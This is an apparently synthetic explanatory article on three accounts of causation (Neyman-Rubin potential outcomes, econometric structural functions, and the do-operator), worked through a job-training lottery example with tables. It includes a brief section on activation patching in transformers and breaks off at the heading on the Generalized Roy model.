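# Potential outcomes, structural functions and do-calculus: three accounts of causation and their use in interventions on neural networks

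## What a causal effect is, and why data alone do not give it

A causal effect is the difference an action makes to an outcome compared with an alternative action. Whether a drug lowers blood pressure and whether a course raises wages are both questions about causal effects. Causal inference is the body of methods for answering such questions from data. Statisticians were late to treat it as a subject of its own. According to Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, very few articles in statistics journals dealt explicitly with causality as recently as the 1990s, and most textbooks only included a warning not to confuse correlation with causation.

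Three accounts of causal effects are now in use, and each grew out of a practical problem. The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman wanted to compare crop varieties in field trials. In a 1923 essay, available in English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, he gave every plot a separate potential yield for every variety. The American statistician Donald Rubin extended the idea to studies without random assignment. Rubin (1974), *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, argued for randomising wherever possible but held that carefully controlled nonrandomised data were often a reasonable substitute. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch studied systems of equations in which several economic quantities determine one another. His student Trygve Haavelmo, as Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer recount in *Ragnar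 Frisch and the Probability Approach*, set out to discover how to test economic laws against data. Economists also needed the answer because they hoped to forecast the effects of post-war policies from Depression-era data, a motive that Heckman and Pinto (2023) stress in *Econometric Causality*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, like others, built on the path diagrams that the geneticist Sewall Wright drew in the 1920s. Pearl gave diagrams of arrows a causal meaning, so that a researcher can work out from the diagram which effects could be learned from the data.

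### A training programme

*Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) uses a job-training programme to illustrate the basic difficulty. Better-educated and more motivated people are more likely to enrol, and also more likely to do well in the labour market whether or not they enrol.

Suppose the organisers of such a programme offer places to half of the applicants by lottery. Let Z = 1 if an applicant gets an offer and 0 if not, let T = 1 if the applicant trains and 0 if not, and let Y be later earnings in thousands. Applicants fall into three types according to their motivation, V, which the analyst does not observe. Always-takers train with or without an offer, because those without one find a place by another route. Compliers train only if they get an offer. Never-takers do not train, even with an offer. The table gives average earnings for each type.

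| Type (level of V) | Share of applicants | Trains with an offer | Trains without an offer | Earnings untrained | Earnings trained | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 20% | yes | yes | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Compliers | 50% | yes | no | 16 | 22 | 6 |
| Never-takers | 30% | no | no | 14 | 14 | 0 |

The trained 45% of applicants are all the always-takers and half of the compliers. The other 55% are the compliers who lost the lottery and all the never-takers.

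### Conditioning and intervening

An analyst who averages earnings, Y, over the people who happened to train is conditioning on T = 1, and the mean she computes is E(Y | T = 1). Intervening means setting T to 1 for every applicant, whatever each would have chosen, and then taking the mean. The result is E(Y(1)), where Y(1) is the potential outcome under training, the amount an applicant would earn if trained. The two means differ because the people who chose to train are a different mix from the applicants as a whole.

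| Group | Always-takers | Compliers | Never-takers | Mean earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who trained | 44.4% | 55.6% | 0% | 25.56 |
| All applicants, if everyone trained | 20% | 50% | 30% | 21.20 |
| Applicants who did not train | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 14.91 |
| All applicants, if nobody trained | 20% | 50% | 30% | 16.20 |

Conditioning on training removes the never-takers from the average and more than doubles the weight of the always-takers. An intervention leaves the mix of applicants unchanged, because it changes only what training affects, and training does not affect how motivated people were when they applied. Heckman and Pinto make the same point about models of this form in general. Setting the treatment from outside changes the outcome but leaves the hidden variable and the lottery as they were, independent of each other, whereas conditioning on the treatment changes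 the distributions of both. Among the trained applicants here, 78% hold an offer, compared with half of all applicants. Every trained applicant without an offer is an always-taker, compared with 29% of those with one. Offer and motivation, which the lottery had made unrelated, are therefore strongly related among the trained applicants.

From the table come three answers to the question of what training does for earnings. The raw gap between trained and untrained applicants is 25.56 − 14.91 = 10.65. The average effect, over all applicants, is 21.20 − 16.20 = 5. The effect on the trained averages the gains of those who actually took the course, the always-takers with a gain of 10 and half of the compliers with a gain of 6:

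(0.20 × 10 + 0.25 × 6) / 0.45 = 7.78.

The raw gap exceeds the effect on the trained because the trained would have earned more even without the course. They would have averaged 17.78, while the untrained averaged 14.91. This difference of 2.87 and the effect of 7.78 add up to the raw gap of 10.65. Motivation produces the difference, since it leads people to train and also raises their earnings by other routes. A variable that causes both treatment and outcome in this way is a confounder, and the resulting distortion in the comparison is confounding.

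Both 7.78 and 5 are causal effects, so the remaining difference between them is not bias. The average effect is 7.78 over the people who train and 5 over everybody, because the people who train are the ones who gain most from training. A ministry thinking of closing the programme should look at 7.78, the loss per trainee. If it is thinking of making the course compulsory, neither figure is the right one, because the extra trainees would be the 55% who now stay out, and their average gain is only 2.73.

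Confounding also has a compact algebraic form. Suppose, more simply than in the table, that training adds the same amount β to everyone's earnings, so that Y = βT + U, where U collects everything else that affects earnings. Then

E(Y | T = t) = βt + E(U | T = t).

The association between T and Y therefore has two sources, and a regression of Y on T mixes them unless the mean of U is the same at every level of T. Heckman and Pinto describe four causal models that share this equation for Y. In the simplest, T and U are unrelated, and the regression recovers β. In two others, either a common cause affects both T and U, or U affects T. The effect of T on Y is still β, but the regression generally gets it wrong. In the last model, T changes U, so training affects Y partly through U, and the regression slope combines the direct effect β with the effect that passes through U. Even a precisely known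 joint distribution of T and Y does not show the direction of causation, so the analyst has to supply it from outside the data.

### One person, one outcome

Confounding is a problem about groups. A deeper obstacle stands in the way even for a single applicant. Someone who took the course has earnings with training on record, and her earnings without it are a matter of conjecture. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference: nobody can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect of the treatment on that unit. ("Unit" is the usual word for whatever receives the treatment, be it a person, a plot or a piece of equipment.)

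Splawa-Neyman had already illustrated the problem with urns. He imagined one urn for each crop variety, holding one ball for each plot of the field, labeled with the variety's potential yield there. Drawing a ball from an urn represents sowing that variety on that plot, and the balls for the same plot then disappear from every other urn.

Holland described two ways around the difficulty. One, which he called the scientific solution, relies on things staying the same. For example, a person can learn what a light switch does to a lamp by flicking it and comparing the room before and after. This comparison requires two assumptions. Temporal stability means that the response to "switch off" does not depend on when one measures it, and causal transience means that having had the switch off does not alter what happens when it goes on. Both are plausible for a lamp but clearly fail for a year of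 schooling, because one arithmetic programme changes how the child would respond to another.

His statistical solution is to estimate the average effect instead of individual effects. The average effect is E(Y(1)) − E(Y(0)), and the two terms can be estimated from different people. If the organisers could assign training itself by lot, and everyone complied, the trained and untrained groups would each be a random sample of all applicants. Their mean earnings would be close to 21.20 and 16.20, a difference of about 5. In the programme as described, however, the lottery determines only who is offered training, and motivation still affects who trains.

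Moving to averages also changes the question, because an average effect can differ from the effect in a particular case. Wang and colleagues repeat a textbook example about a bet that pays $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. Calling heads rather than tails has an average effect of zero, and a perfect experiment on thousands of players would find this. But for a player who called heads and lost, calling tails would have made a difference of $10,000.

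### Defining, identifying and estimating

Heckman and Pinto separate three tasks that researchers often conflate. Defining an effect means writing down a model and specifying a hypothetical change, which requires no data. Identifying the effect means determining whether it could be computed from the distribution of the observable variables, given stated assumptions and an unlimited sample. Estimating the effect means approximating it from the sample one has.

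Data alone do not identify the effects of the training programme, because two cells of the first table can never be observed: the earnings of always-takers without training and the earnings of never-takers with it. If never-takers would earn 24 with training instead of 14, every applicant would still make the same choice and earn the same amount. The records of Z, T and Y would not change, but the average effect would rise from 5 to 8. If that cell stayed at 14 but always-takers would earn 30 without training, the course would have no effect on them. The records would again be identical, but the average effect would be 3 and the effect on the trained would fall from 7.78 to 3.33. Data on more applicants would not show which version is true, because all three produce the same records.

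Measuring motivation would not be enough here either. Analysts often assume that treatment is as good as random among people with the same observed characteristics (the ignorability assumption), and then compare treated and untreated people who share those characteristics. This requires both treated and untreated people of every kind, but this programme has no untrained always-takers. A further assumption has to make up for the missing group, and it has to come from knowledge of the subject. Cinelli and colleagues call identifying assumptions untestable by nature, and therefore think statisticians cannot run the field on their own.

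In estimation, the more familiar worry is that a sample of a few hundred applicants will contain too many compliers by chance. But the fundamental problem also affects estimation. The variance that Splawa-Neyman derived for the difference between two varieties' average yields depends on the correlation between the two varieties' yields on the same plot, which can't be observed because no plot grows both. He advised setting the correlation to 1 and accepting that the resulting margin of error might be too wide.

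Heckman and Pinto accuse statisticians of letting the method of measurement decide what counts as an effect. They cite Holland, who they say defines causal effects only for experimental manipulations. This reading is harsher than Holland's text warrants. He borrows the language of experiments but denies that an experiment is the only proper setting for discussing causes. He requires only that each unit could have received either treatment, whether or not anyone could arrange this in practice. Under this condition, schooling can count as a cause of a student's test score, but race cannot.

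### The parts of a transformer

Researchers who study neural networks have adopted much of this vocabulary, and they can inspect nearly everything inside the networks they study. A neural network is a long calculation, carried out in layers, that turns an input, coded as numbers, into an output. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to stored weights and passes the results on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one run to the next. The numbers the network computes between input and output are called its activations, and they change with every input.

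Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The network then keeps a running vector for each position in the text, and researchers call these vectors the residual stream. A typical layer contains several attention heads and one feed-forward block. An attention head carries information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, uses them to average information from those positions, and produces a vector. The feed-forward block works on each position separately.

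What matters most for later experiments is how these components combine. None of them replaces the running vector. Each reads a rescaled copy of it and adds its own output:

new vector = old vector + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. This vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything that the components added. The components still depend on one another, because the input to those in later layers includes what earlier ones added. A head in layer 3 can affect the output directly, through its own term in the sum, and indirectly, by changing what a head in layer 10 computes.

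An experimenter with access to the network's code can stop the calculation at any point, overwrite any activation, and let the rest run with the new value. Everything computed before that point stays the same. The new value can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value that the same component took on a different input (activation patching). This is a full intervention, as if the ministry could set T for an applicant without changing her motivation.

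The network also behaves like Holland's lamp. Its weights do not change between runs and, if the experimenter starts each run afresh, no run affects the next, so both of Holland's assumptions hold by construction, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Suppose the experimenter gives a model the words "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" and records the score for "Paris", then runs the same words again with one attention head's output set to zero. The difference between the two scores is the effect of that change on a single unit, this network reading this sentence. Nobody can observe this kind of effect for an applicant to the training programme.

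## Potential outcomes: causation as a comparison of treatments

The potential-outcomes account defines the effect of training on an applicant as a comparison of her potential earnings with training, Y(1), and without it, Y(0), usually the difference Y(1) − Y(0). Imbens and Rubin (2015) define both potential outcomes for a unit at a particular moment. A person today and the same person tomorrow are different units, so a before-and-after comparison needs assumptions like those Holland made for the lamp. The definition does not depend on which treatment she actually received, and it requires no theory of how earnings or headaches come about.

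Besides the average effect and the effect on the trained, an analyst can take the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over other groups, such as women or people who would have found work whether or not they were trained. The last group matters in a study of wages, because people without a job have no wage to compare.

How each unit comes to receive its treatment is a separate matter, which Imbens and Rubin call the assignment mechanism. They illustrate it with four imaginary patients and the years each would survive.

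| Patient | Years with drug | Years with surgery | Effect of surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | +6 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | +2 |

Suppose a doctor knows this table and gives each patient the better treatment. Patients 1 and 3 have surgery and survive 6 years on average, while patients 2 and 4 take the drug and survive 7. Her patients survive 6.5 years on average, longer than if all four had received the same treatment. But comparing the two groups suggests that surgery shortens life by a year, although on average it adds two. The comparison misleads because she chose treatments based on the potential outcomes. Rubin treats causal inference as a missing-data problem because each patient's record lacks one of the two potential outcomes, and the assignment mechanism determines which one is missing.

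### Stable treatments and separate units

Giving each person only two potential outcomes requires an assumption, which Rubin named the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA) in 1980. Under SUTVA, the treatments other units receive do not change a unit's potential outcomes (no interference), and no treatment has several versions that would lead to different outcomes for the same unit.

Imbens and Rubin illustrate interference, where one person's treatment affects another's outcome, with two people who have headaches in the same room. If one person's complaining can prolong the other's headache, each has four potential outcomes, one for every combination of who takes an aspirin, and there are six possible comparisons between those outcomes. With a hundred people, each would have 2¹⁰⁰ potential outcomes. Interference is also likely in job training, another of their examples, because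 a large programme can send many trainees after the same jobs. A lottery among a few hundred applicants would then be a poor guide to the effects of a national scheme. Researchers can sometimes prevent interference through study design. Agricultural experimenters leave unfertilised strips between plots to stop fertiliser leaching from one to the next, and education researchers can treat a whole school as the unit.

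The second part of the assumption fails if some aspirin tablets are old and weak. It also fails in the training programme if always-takers who lose the lottery end up on a worse course, because "earnings if trained" then has two values for the same person. The analyst can list the two courses as separate treatments, or choose a coarser outcome that the difference between the courses may not affect, such as whether the person has a job.

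If each treatment has only one version, the analyst can link potential outcomes to recorded data by assuming consistency. This means that a person's observed outcome equals her potential outcome under the treatment she received, or Y = Y(T). For example, the recorded earnings of an applicant who trained are her Y(1).

The epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman told a recent conference that valid causal inference mostly does not need SUTVA, according to the blog post *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026). One of her reasons is that researchers can now model spillovers between units directly. This is a fair criticism of studies that assume there are no spillovers, but a model of spillovers still requires assumptions about who can affect whom. Her other reason is that real outcomes involve chance, which conflicts with the "deterministic potential outcomes" that the post gives as the second half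 of SUTVA. Imbens and Rubin's version does not require determinism, since they allow a potential outcome to be random.

### No causation without manipulation

Holland counted something as a cause only if each unit could have received either treatment. The slogan he coined with Rubin, "no causation without manipulation", sums up this condition. An attribute, such as being a woman, has one value for each unit, and Holland argued that changing it would turn the unit into a different one. The unit's second potential outcome is then undefined, and so is the effect, which is defined as a comparison of the two outcomes.

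Holland compared three explanations of a good exam result. "Because her teacher coached her" is a causal statement, since she could have gone without coaching. "Because she is a woman" only means that women did better than men on the exam. He found "Because she studied" hard to classify. An experimenter could perhaps stop her from studying, but that would be imposed on her, while the sentence is about something she chose to do. Holland read the old dispute over smoking and lung cancer in the same way. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that smoking might merely mark a genetic difference between people. Others replied, among other things, that cancer rates rise with the amount smoked and are lower among people who have quit. Both replies treat smoking as something a person can do more or less of.

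Imbens and Rubin hold a milder version, in which a causal question is better defined the more precisely the researcher describes the manipulation. "The effect of race" is too vague, but changing the ethnicity an employer would infer from a CV is a definite treatment with a definite effect. Critics object that even this requirement excludes legitimate causes. Imbens (2020), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, thinks the requirement has appealed to economists because so much of their empirical work is about policies, which somebody has to be able to carry out.

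A state that people can change may still make a poor treatment. Wang and colleagues cite the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, who use the example of the effect of obesity (a body mass index above 30) on heart disease. Someone with an index of 32 could get down to 25 by exercising, eating less, having surgery or taking up smoking, and her risk of heart disease would depend on which she did. "Her risk if she were not obese" therefore has no single value, so consistency cannot connect it to the medical records. A particular diet followed for a year would not have this problem as a treatment.

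### The adjustment formula

Two further assumptions, ignorability and positivity, allow an analyst to compute the average effect from records of people who chose their own treatment. Let X be the characteristics she has measured, all fixed before treatment. Ignorability means that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes given X, written T ⫫ Y(t) | X. Positivity means that people at every level of X have some chance of each treatment, so 0 < P(T = 1 | X = x) < 1.

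The derivation takes three lines:

E(Y(t)) = Σₓ E(Y(t) | X = x) P(X = x)

= Σₓ E(Y(t) | T = t, X = x) P(X = x)

= Σₓ E(Y | T = t, X = x) P(X = x).

The first line splits the population into groups by X and takes the weighted average of their means. Ignorability justifies the second, because within a group the people who received t have the same mean Y(t) as everyone else, and positivity ensures that there are such people. Consistency lets us replace Y(t), which we cannot observe for everyone, with the recorded outcome Y of those who received t. The final line, called the adjustment formula, contains only observable quantities. The average effect is its value at t = 1 minus its value at t = 0.

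The formula weights each group by its share of the whole population, P(X = x), whereas the raw mean among the trained weights each group by its share of the trained, P(X = x | T = 1).

The potential outcomes account does not require knowing how the measured characteristics came to be related to one another, which is one of its strengths. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forests, where the sizes of neighbouring trees are correlated without a causal arrow between them. Gorbach and colleagues construct a case with four such characteristics. Two of them, C₁ and C₂, make treatment more likely and also raise the outcome, which averages 4 + C₁ + C₂ without treatment and 2 + C₁ + C₂ with it. Adjusting for all four characteristics recovers the true effect of −2 without a model of how they are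 related, whereas no diagram made only of one-way arrows without loops can represent their relations as they stand. The same adjustment works when two characteristics cause each other in a loop. Gorbach and colleagues add that drawing the characteristics as a single node often avoids the difficulty with diagrams.

Positivity is easier to overlook. In Lord's paradox, a university wants to know how its dining-hall diet affects the weight of male and female students. For both sexes, the average weight is the same in June as in September. One statistician concludes that the diet has no effect on either sex. Another compares men and women who started at the same weight, finds that the men gained more, and concludes that the diet affects the sexes differently. As Imbens and Rubin point out, every student ate the university's food, so the data contain no one's weight under any other diet. Either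 conclusion could be right, depending on what one assumes about those missing weights.

Positivity can also fail in a sample even when it holds in the population. In Gorbach and colleagues' example, units with a very high C₁ + C₂ have some chance of going untreated, but a modest sample may contain no untreated units with such values.

### Why the randomised experiment is the model case

An experimenter who assigns treatment at random knows the assignment mechanism because she designed it. Assignment does not depend on anyone's potential outcomes, so ignorability holds without adjusting for any characteristics, measured or unmeasured. Positivity holds because she sets the chances of each treatment herself. Holland called the difference in average outcomes between the groups the prima facie causal effect, and under random assignment it equals the average effect. Cinelli and colleagues say randomisation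 is still the gold standard. American drug regulators insist on it, and large technology companies run hundreds of thousands of experiments a year.

Randomisation does not guarantee SUTVA. In some early trials of AIDS drugs, many patients took only some of their assigned treatment and shared the rest with other patients, hoping to avoid placebos.

The founders of the method, Neyman and Fisher, disagreed about what an experiment should test. At a meeting of the Royal Statistical Society in 1935, Neyman said he wanted to test whether two treatments gave the same average yield over a whole field, and he called their effects on single plots an academic question. Fisher's hypothesis was that the treatment made no difference to any plot. Under this hypothesis, each plot's unobserved outcome equals its observed one, so the experimenter can calculate exactly how often random assignment alone would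 produce a difference as large as the one observed. A treatment that helps half the plots and harms the other half by the same amount would satisfy Neyman's hypothesis but violate Fisher's.

### Treatments that vary over time

Patients and trainees often receive treatment in stages, and what happens after one stage affects who gets the next. Robins, a biostatistician, extended potential outcomes to this case in 1986 with the g-formula, which generalises the adjustment formula.

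Suppose a different programme has two courses. A lottery decides who takes the spring course (T₁ = 1). By midsummer some people have found work (X = 1). In the autumn, 20% of those in work and 80% of those out of work, chosen at random within each group, take the second course (T₂ = 1). The spring course raises earnings only by helping people find work.

| Spring course | In work by midsummer | Share of spring group | Earnings without autumn course | Earnings with autumn course |
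|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 60% | 24 | 26 |
| yes | no | 40% | 14 | 16 |
| no | yes | 40% | 24 | 26 |
| no | no | 60% | 14 | 16 |

People who took both courses earn 18.73 on average and people who took neither earn 21.27. The courses appear to do harm because most people who took both were out of work in the summer. Comparing people with the same X gives a gain of 2 at either level, but this leaves out the part of the spring course's effect that comes from helping people find work. X is a confounder for the autumn course and a result of the spring one, so ignoring it and adjusting for it in the usual way both give the wrong answer.

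The g-formula handles X differently for each course:

E(Y(t₁, t₂)) = Σₓ E(Y | T₁ = t₁, X = x, T₂ = t₂) P(X = x | T₁ = t₁).

The derivation applies the earlier steps once per period. Because of the lottery, people with T₁ = t₁ have the same mean Y(t₁, t₂) as everyone. The next step is to average over X within that group. At each level of X the autumn course is as good as randomly assigned, so people with T₂ = t₂ have the same mean Y(t₁, t₂) as others at that level, and by consistency their recorded outcomes equal Y(t₁, t₂). The weights are now the shares of people in and out of work that the chosen spring treatment would produce. With both courses the mean is 0.6 × 26 + 0.4 × 16 = 22, and with neither it is 0.4 × 24 + 0.6 × 14 = 18. The two courses together raise mean earnings by 4, of which 2 comes from the autumn course and 2 from the extra people in work.

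### When only the offer is random

In the original training programme, the lottery determines who gets an offer, and applicants then decide whether to train. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, worked out what can be learned from such a lottery. They gave the treatment potential values too: T(1) is whether an applicant would train with an offer, and T(0) is whether she would train without one. The four possible response types are the always-takers, compliers and never-takers already seen in the programme, and defiers, who would train only without an offer.

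The result needs the offer, Z, to change how many people train, and it rests on three further assumptions. Exogeneity means that the offer is independent of the potential outcomes and of the response types, as a fair lottery ensures. Exclusion means that an offer affects earnings only through training. A lottery cannot ensure this, because an applicant might impress employers with the offer letter alone. Monotonicity means that an offer never makes anyone less likely to train, which rules out defiers. (It turns out to be equivalent to a separability condition in economists' models of choice.)

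Under exogeneity and exclusion, the gap in mean earnings between applicants with and without an offer comes only from people whose training the offer changes:

The difference E(Y | Z = 1) − E(Y | Z = 0) equals the share of compliers times their average effect, minus the share of defiers times their average effect.

Without monotonicity, this gap can be zero even if training helps everybody. With 50% compliers who gain 6 each and 10% defiers who gain 30 each, both terms equal 3 and cancel. If there are no defiers, the second term disappears, and dividing the gap by the share of compliers gives the average effect of training on them. That share is then the difference in training rates between the two groups, which can be observed.

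| Response type | Share | Earnings with an offer | Earnings without an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 20% | 30 | 30 |
| Compliers | 50% | 22 | 16 |
| Never-takers | 30% | 14 | 14 |
| All applicants | 100% | 21.2 | 18.2 |

With an offer 70% of applicants train, and without one 20% do. The estimate is therefore

(21.2 − 18.2) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 3 / 0.5 = 6,

which is the compliers' effect in the original table. (The 21.2 equals the mean if everyone trained, but only because training does nothing for never-takers.) Imbens and Angrist called this the local average treatment effect. It is the right figure for a ministry that is considering an offer for every applicant, because the extra trainees would be the compliers who lost the lottery.

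They applied the idea to the American draft lottery of the Vietnam era, which set men's conscription priority by date of birth. Comparing the later earnings of men with low and high lottery numbers gives the effect of military service on those who would have served with a low number but not with a high one. Monotonicity is plausible there, but less so when two officials with different admission rates screen applicants for a social programme. The more lenient official would have to accept every applicant the stricter one accepts, which is unlikely if they weigh several criteria differently.

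Imbens gives results of this kind as one reason economists favour potential outcomes. Monotonicity is easy to state in terms of T(1) and T(0), and the notation can represent effects that differ from person to person.

The programme's records also give mean earnings for the other types. Applicants who train without an offer must be always-takers, and their mean is 30. Those who refuse an offer must be never-takers, and their mean is 14. But the records include no untrained always-takers, so no analysis of this lottery can determine the effect of training on them. Another experiment could, for example if the organisers closed the other route to training for everyone who lost. Nobody without an offer would then train, and the untrained always-takers would earn 20 on average. The calculation would become (21.2 − 16.2) / (0.7 − 0) = 7.14, the average effect for always-takers and compliers together.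 The original lottery gave an effect of 6 for the compliers, so the always-takers' effect would have to be 10.

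## Structural functions: the econometric account

The econometric account derives potential outcomes from something more basic, a structural function. This is a stable map from the direct causes of a variable to its value. For earnings in the training programme it has the form

Y = g(T, V),

where T is training and V is motivation, which in this example stands for everything else that affects earnings. The earnings columns of the programme's first table are this function written out. For a complier, g(0, V) is 16 and g(1, V) is 22. The potential outcome Y(1) is simply g(1, V), the value of the function when its first input is 1, and the effect of training is the change in Y when T changes and V stays the same. This definition holds whether or not anyone observes V, however T and V are related in the data, and whether or not an experimenter could set T.

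Frisch concluded that causation is a feature of models. Heckman and Pinto quote his 1930 description of causality as "essentially a problem regarding our way of thinking". An applicant has one level of motivation and either trains or does not, so comparing her earnings in both cases means imagining a change in her training while her motivation stays the same. Frisch's claim does not make effects imaginary, because whether g describes real applicants correctly is still a question about the world.

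The function also has a direction, from cause to effect, even though its equation can be solved for either variable. A taxi fare is a stable function of the distance travelled, and a passenger can work out the distance from the fare. The reversed formula is just as stable, but paying the driver more after the journey does not increase the distance travelled.

### Autonomy

Frisch called a relationship autonomous if it stays the same when its inputs, or other equations in the system, change. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), Haavelmo illustrated the idea with a car. Tests on a flat, dry road would establish an accurate relation between throttle pressure and top speed, and a driver could rely on it. The relation would no longer hold once something in the engine changed, but the physical laws behind it, such as those of friction, would still apply.

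In the training programme, the raw gap in earnings between trained and untrained applicants, currently 10.65, resembles the throttle relation. If the organisers closed the other route to training, always-takers without an offer would join the untrained, and the gap would fall to 8.59. The function g would not change, so training would still add 10, 6 or 0 to an applicant's earnings, depending on her type. An analyst who knew g could calculate the new gap in advance, but one who had recorded only the old gap would have to measure it again.

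No economic function is autonomous under every change. If a national scheme trained so many people that wages fell in the trades they entered, g itself would change. Heckman and Pinto therefore think that Rubin's stable unit treatment value assumption conflates the autonomy of g with the absence of effects that work through the whole market.

### Haavelmo's hypothetical variation

Haavelmo turned Frisch's thought experiment into a method that economists could apply to data. In a 1943 paper he took a linear equation, held the unobserved causes at a chosen value, and varied the remaining input by hypothesis. The variation is hypothetical in that it is independent of all the other causes of the outcome, even if the input and those causes move together in every data set. Heckman and Pinto (2013), in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, call his paper the first rigorous treatment of causality, although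 Neyman had defined effects through potential yields twenty years earlier. Haavelmo's contribution was to define effects within a system of equations that also explains how the inputs get their values.

For the training programme, that system needs a second function, T = f(Z, V), which gives an applicant's decision for each combination of offer and motivation. Haavelmo's hypothetical variation averages g(1, V) over all applicants, while conditioning on T = 1 averages it only over applicants for whom f(Z, V) = 1.

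Economists can rarely carry out such a variation. Hoover and Juselius write in *Experiments, Passive Observation and Scenario Analysis* that Haavelmo compared economic data to the results of experiments that Nature runs and the economist only observes. They find his use of the analogy unsystematic but important. Under the analogy, an economist must first state which experiment would answer the question, and then ask whether anything like it has occurred naturally.

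### Four policy questions

Heckman and Pinto distinguish four kinds of policy question, which they label P1 to P4.

| Policy question | Example from the training programme |
|---|---|
| P1: What did a programme do where it ran? | Did last year's course raise earnings? |
| P2: How did it have this effect? | Did trainees learn useful skills, or do employers value the certificate? |
| P3: What would the same programme do elsewhere? | What would the course do in a town with keener applicants? |
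| P4: What would a programme do that nobody has tried? | What would happen if the organisers charged a fee? |

A good experiment can answer P1 without a theory of how the course works, but its result may mislead when applied to another town. Suppose 40% of the applicants in the new town are always-takers, 40% are compliers and 20% are never-takers. If g is the same in both towns, the average effect in the new town is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.4. The original town's figure of 5 would be wrong there, even if it came from a flawless experiment.

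Frisch and his successors built their models to answer P4. There are no data on an untried policy, so the analyst has to describe it as a new combination of inputs whose effects she already knows. Heckman and Pinto cite the economist Daniel McFadden's successful forecast of demand for a new transport system in the San Francisco Bay area. They also quote the economist Frank Knight, who made the point in 1921 that knowledge is a problem because the future differs from the past, and that the problem can be solved only because the future also resembles the past. In the econometric models, the autonomous functions are supposed to stay the same from past to future.

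Heckman and Pinto accept that an analyst can often answer a narrow question with a small part of the full model. They call this Marschak's Maxim, after the economist Jacob Marschak. For example, a ministry that only wants to know whether last year's course worked does not need a theory of why people enrol.

### Fixing a treatment

Econometricians express the thought experiment by fixing the treatment. Fixing T at 1 means replacing T with 1 in the equation for earnings and leaving the other equations unchanged.

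| | Equation for training | Equation for earnings |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | T = f(Z, V) | Y = g(T, V) |
| With T fixed at 1 | T = f(Z, V) | Y(1) = g(1, V) |

When treatment is fixed, an applicant still chooses whether to train, but her earnings no longer depend on that choice. Keeping the choice in the model matters for the effect on the trained, E(Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1), which is the average difference between earnings with and without training among people who chose to train. Pearl's do-operator instead deletes the equation for T. Heckman and Pinto emphasize this difference, while Pearl calls the two operations equivalent.

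Probability theory has no operation that corresponds to fixing, because a joint distribution does not show which variable responds to which. Heckman and Pinto solve this by writing a second model, in which ordinary conditioning has the same result as fixing in the first.

### The hypothetical model

The second model contains an additional variable, T̃, which replaces T as an input to earnings.

| Observed model | Hypothetical model |
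|---|---|
| T = f(Z, V) | T = f(Z, V) |
| Y = g(T, V) | Y = g(T̃, V) |
| no T̃ | T̃ comes from outside and is independent of Z, V and T |

T̃ is like a coin that the organisers toss after each applicant has announced her decision. They record the decision, but the coin determines whether she takes the course. T affects nothing in this model, and everything T used to affect now depends on T̃. The functions f and g, and the distributions of Z and V, are the same as before.

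Because the coin has nothing to do with motivation, the applicants with T̃ = 1 are a fair sample of everybody. With a subscript h for the hypothetical model and e for the observed (empirical) one,

E_h(Y | T̃ = 1) = E(Y(1)) = 21.20.

The effect on the trained is also an ordinary difference between conditional means:

E_h(Y | T̃ = 1, T = 1) − E_h(Y | T̃ = 0, T = 1) = 25.56 − 17.78 = 7.78.

The 17.78 is the mean for people who decided to train but were excluded by the coin toss. The programme's records include no such people, so the formula defines the effect without identifying it.

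### Two rules for getting back to the data

To identify an effect, the analyst has to replace distributions from the hypothetical model with observed ones. The two models coincide wherever T̃ and T happen to have the same value, since g then receives the same inputs in both. For any other variables W in the observed model,

P_h(Y | T̃ = t, T = t, W) = P_e(Y | T = t, W).

Heckman and Pinto's two rules follow from this equality:

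If Y ⫫ T | (T̃, W), then P_h(Y | T̃ = t, W) = P_e(Y | T = t, W).

If Y ⫫ T̃ | (T, W), then P_h(Y | T = t, W) = P_e(Y | T = t, W).

In both rules, the independence condition lets the analyst add the missing "T = t" or "T̃ = t" on the left without changing the distribution, and the rule then follows from the equality above. The rules also hold with another variable in place of Y. For instance, the coin has no influence on motivation, so by the second rule always-takers make up 44.4% of the people who decide to train in both models.

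The first rule deals with the confounder. In the hypothetical model, earnings have two direct causes, T̃ and V. Once an analyst knows both, an applicant's own decision reveals nothing more about her earnings, so Y ⫫ T | (T̃, V). The rule then gives

P_h(Y | T̃ = t, V) = P_e(Y | T = t, V).

V has the same distribution in both models, and averaging over it yields

E(Y(t)) = Σᵥ E_e(Y | T = t, V = v) P(V = v).

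This is the same adjustment formula, with motivation replacing the measured characteristics X. Here ignorability follows from the equations, whereas the potential-outcomes account assumes it directly. This doesn't make ignorability more certain, because the analyst has to assume the equations, but they show what would have to be true of applicants for it to hold.

In the training programme, the formula fails because no never-takers are trained. The analyst also does not observe V. She needs a substitute for V that she can connect to the records, and economists derive one from a theory of how people choose.

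### The Generalized Roy model

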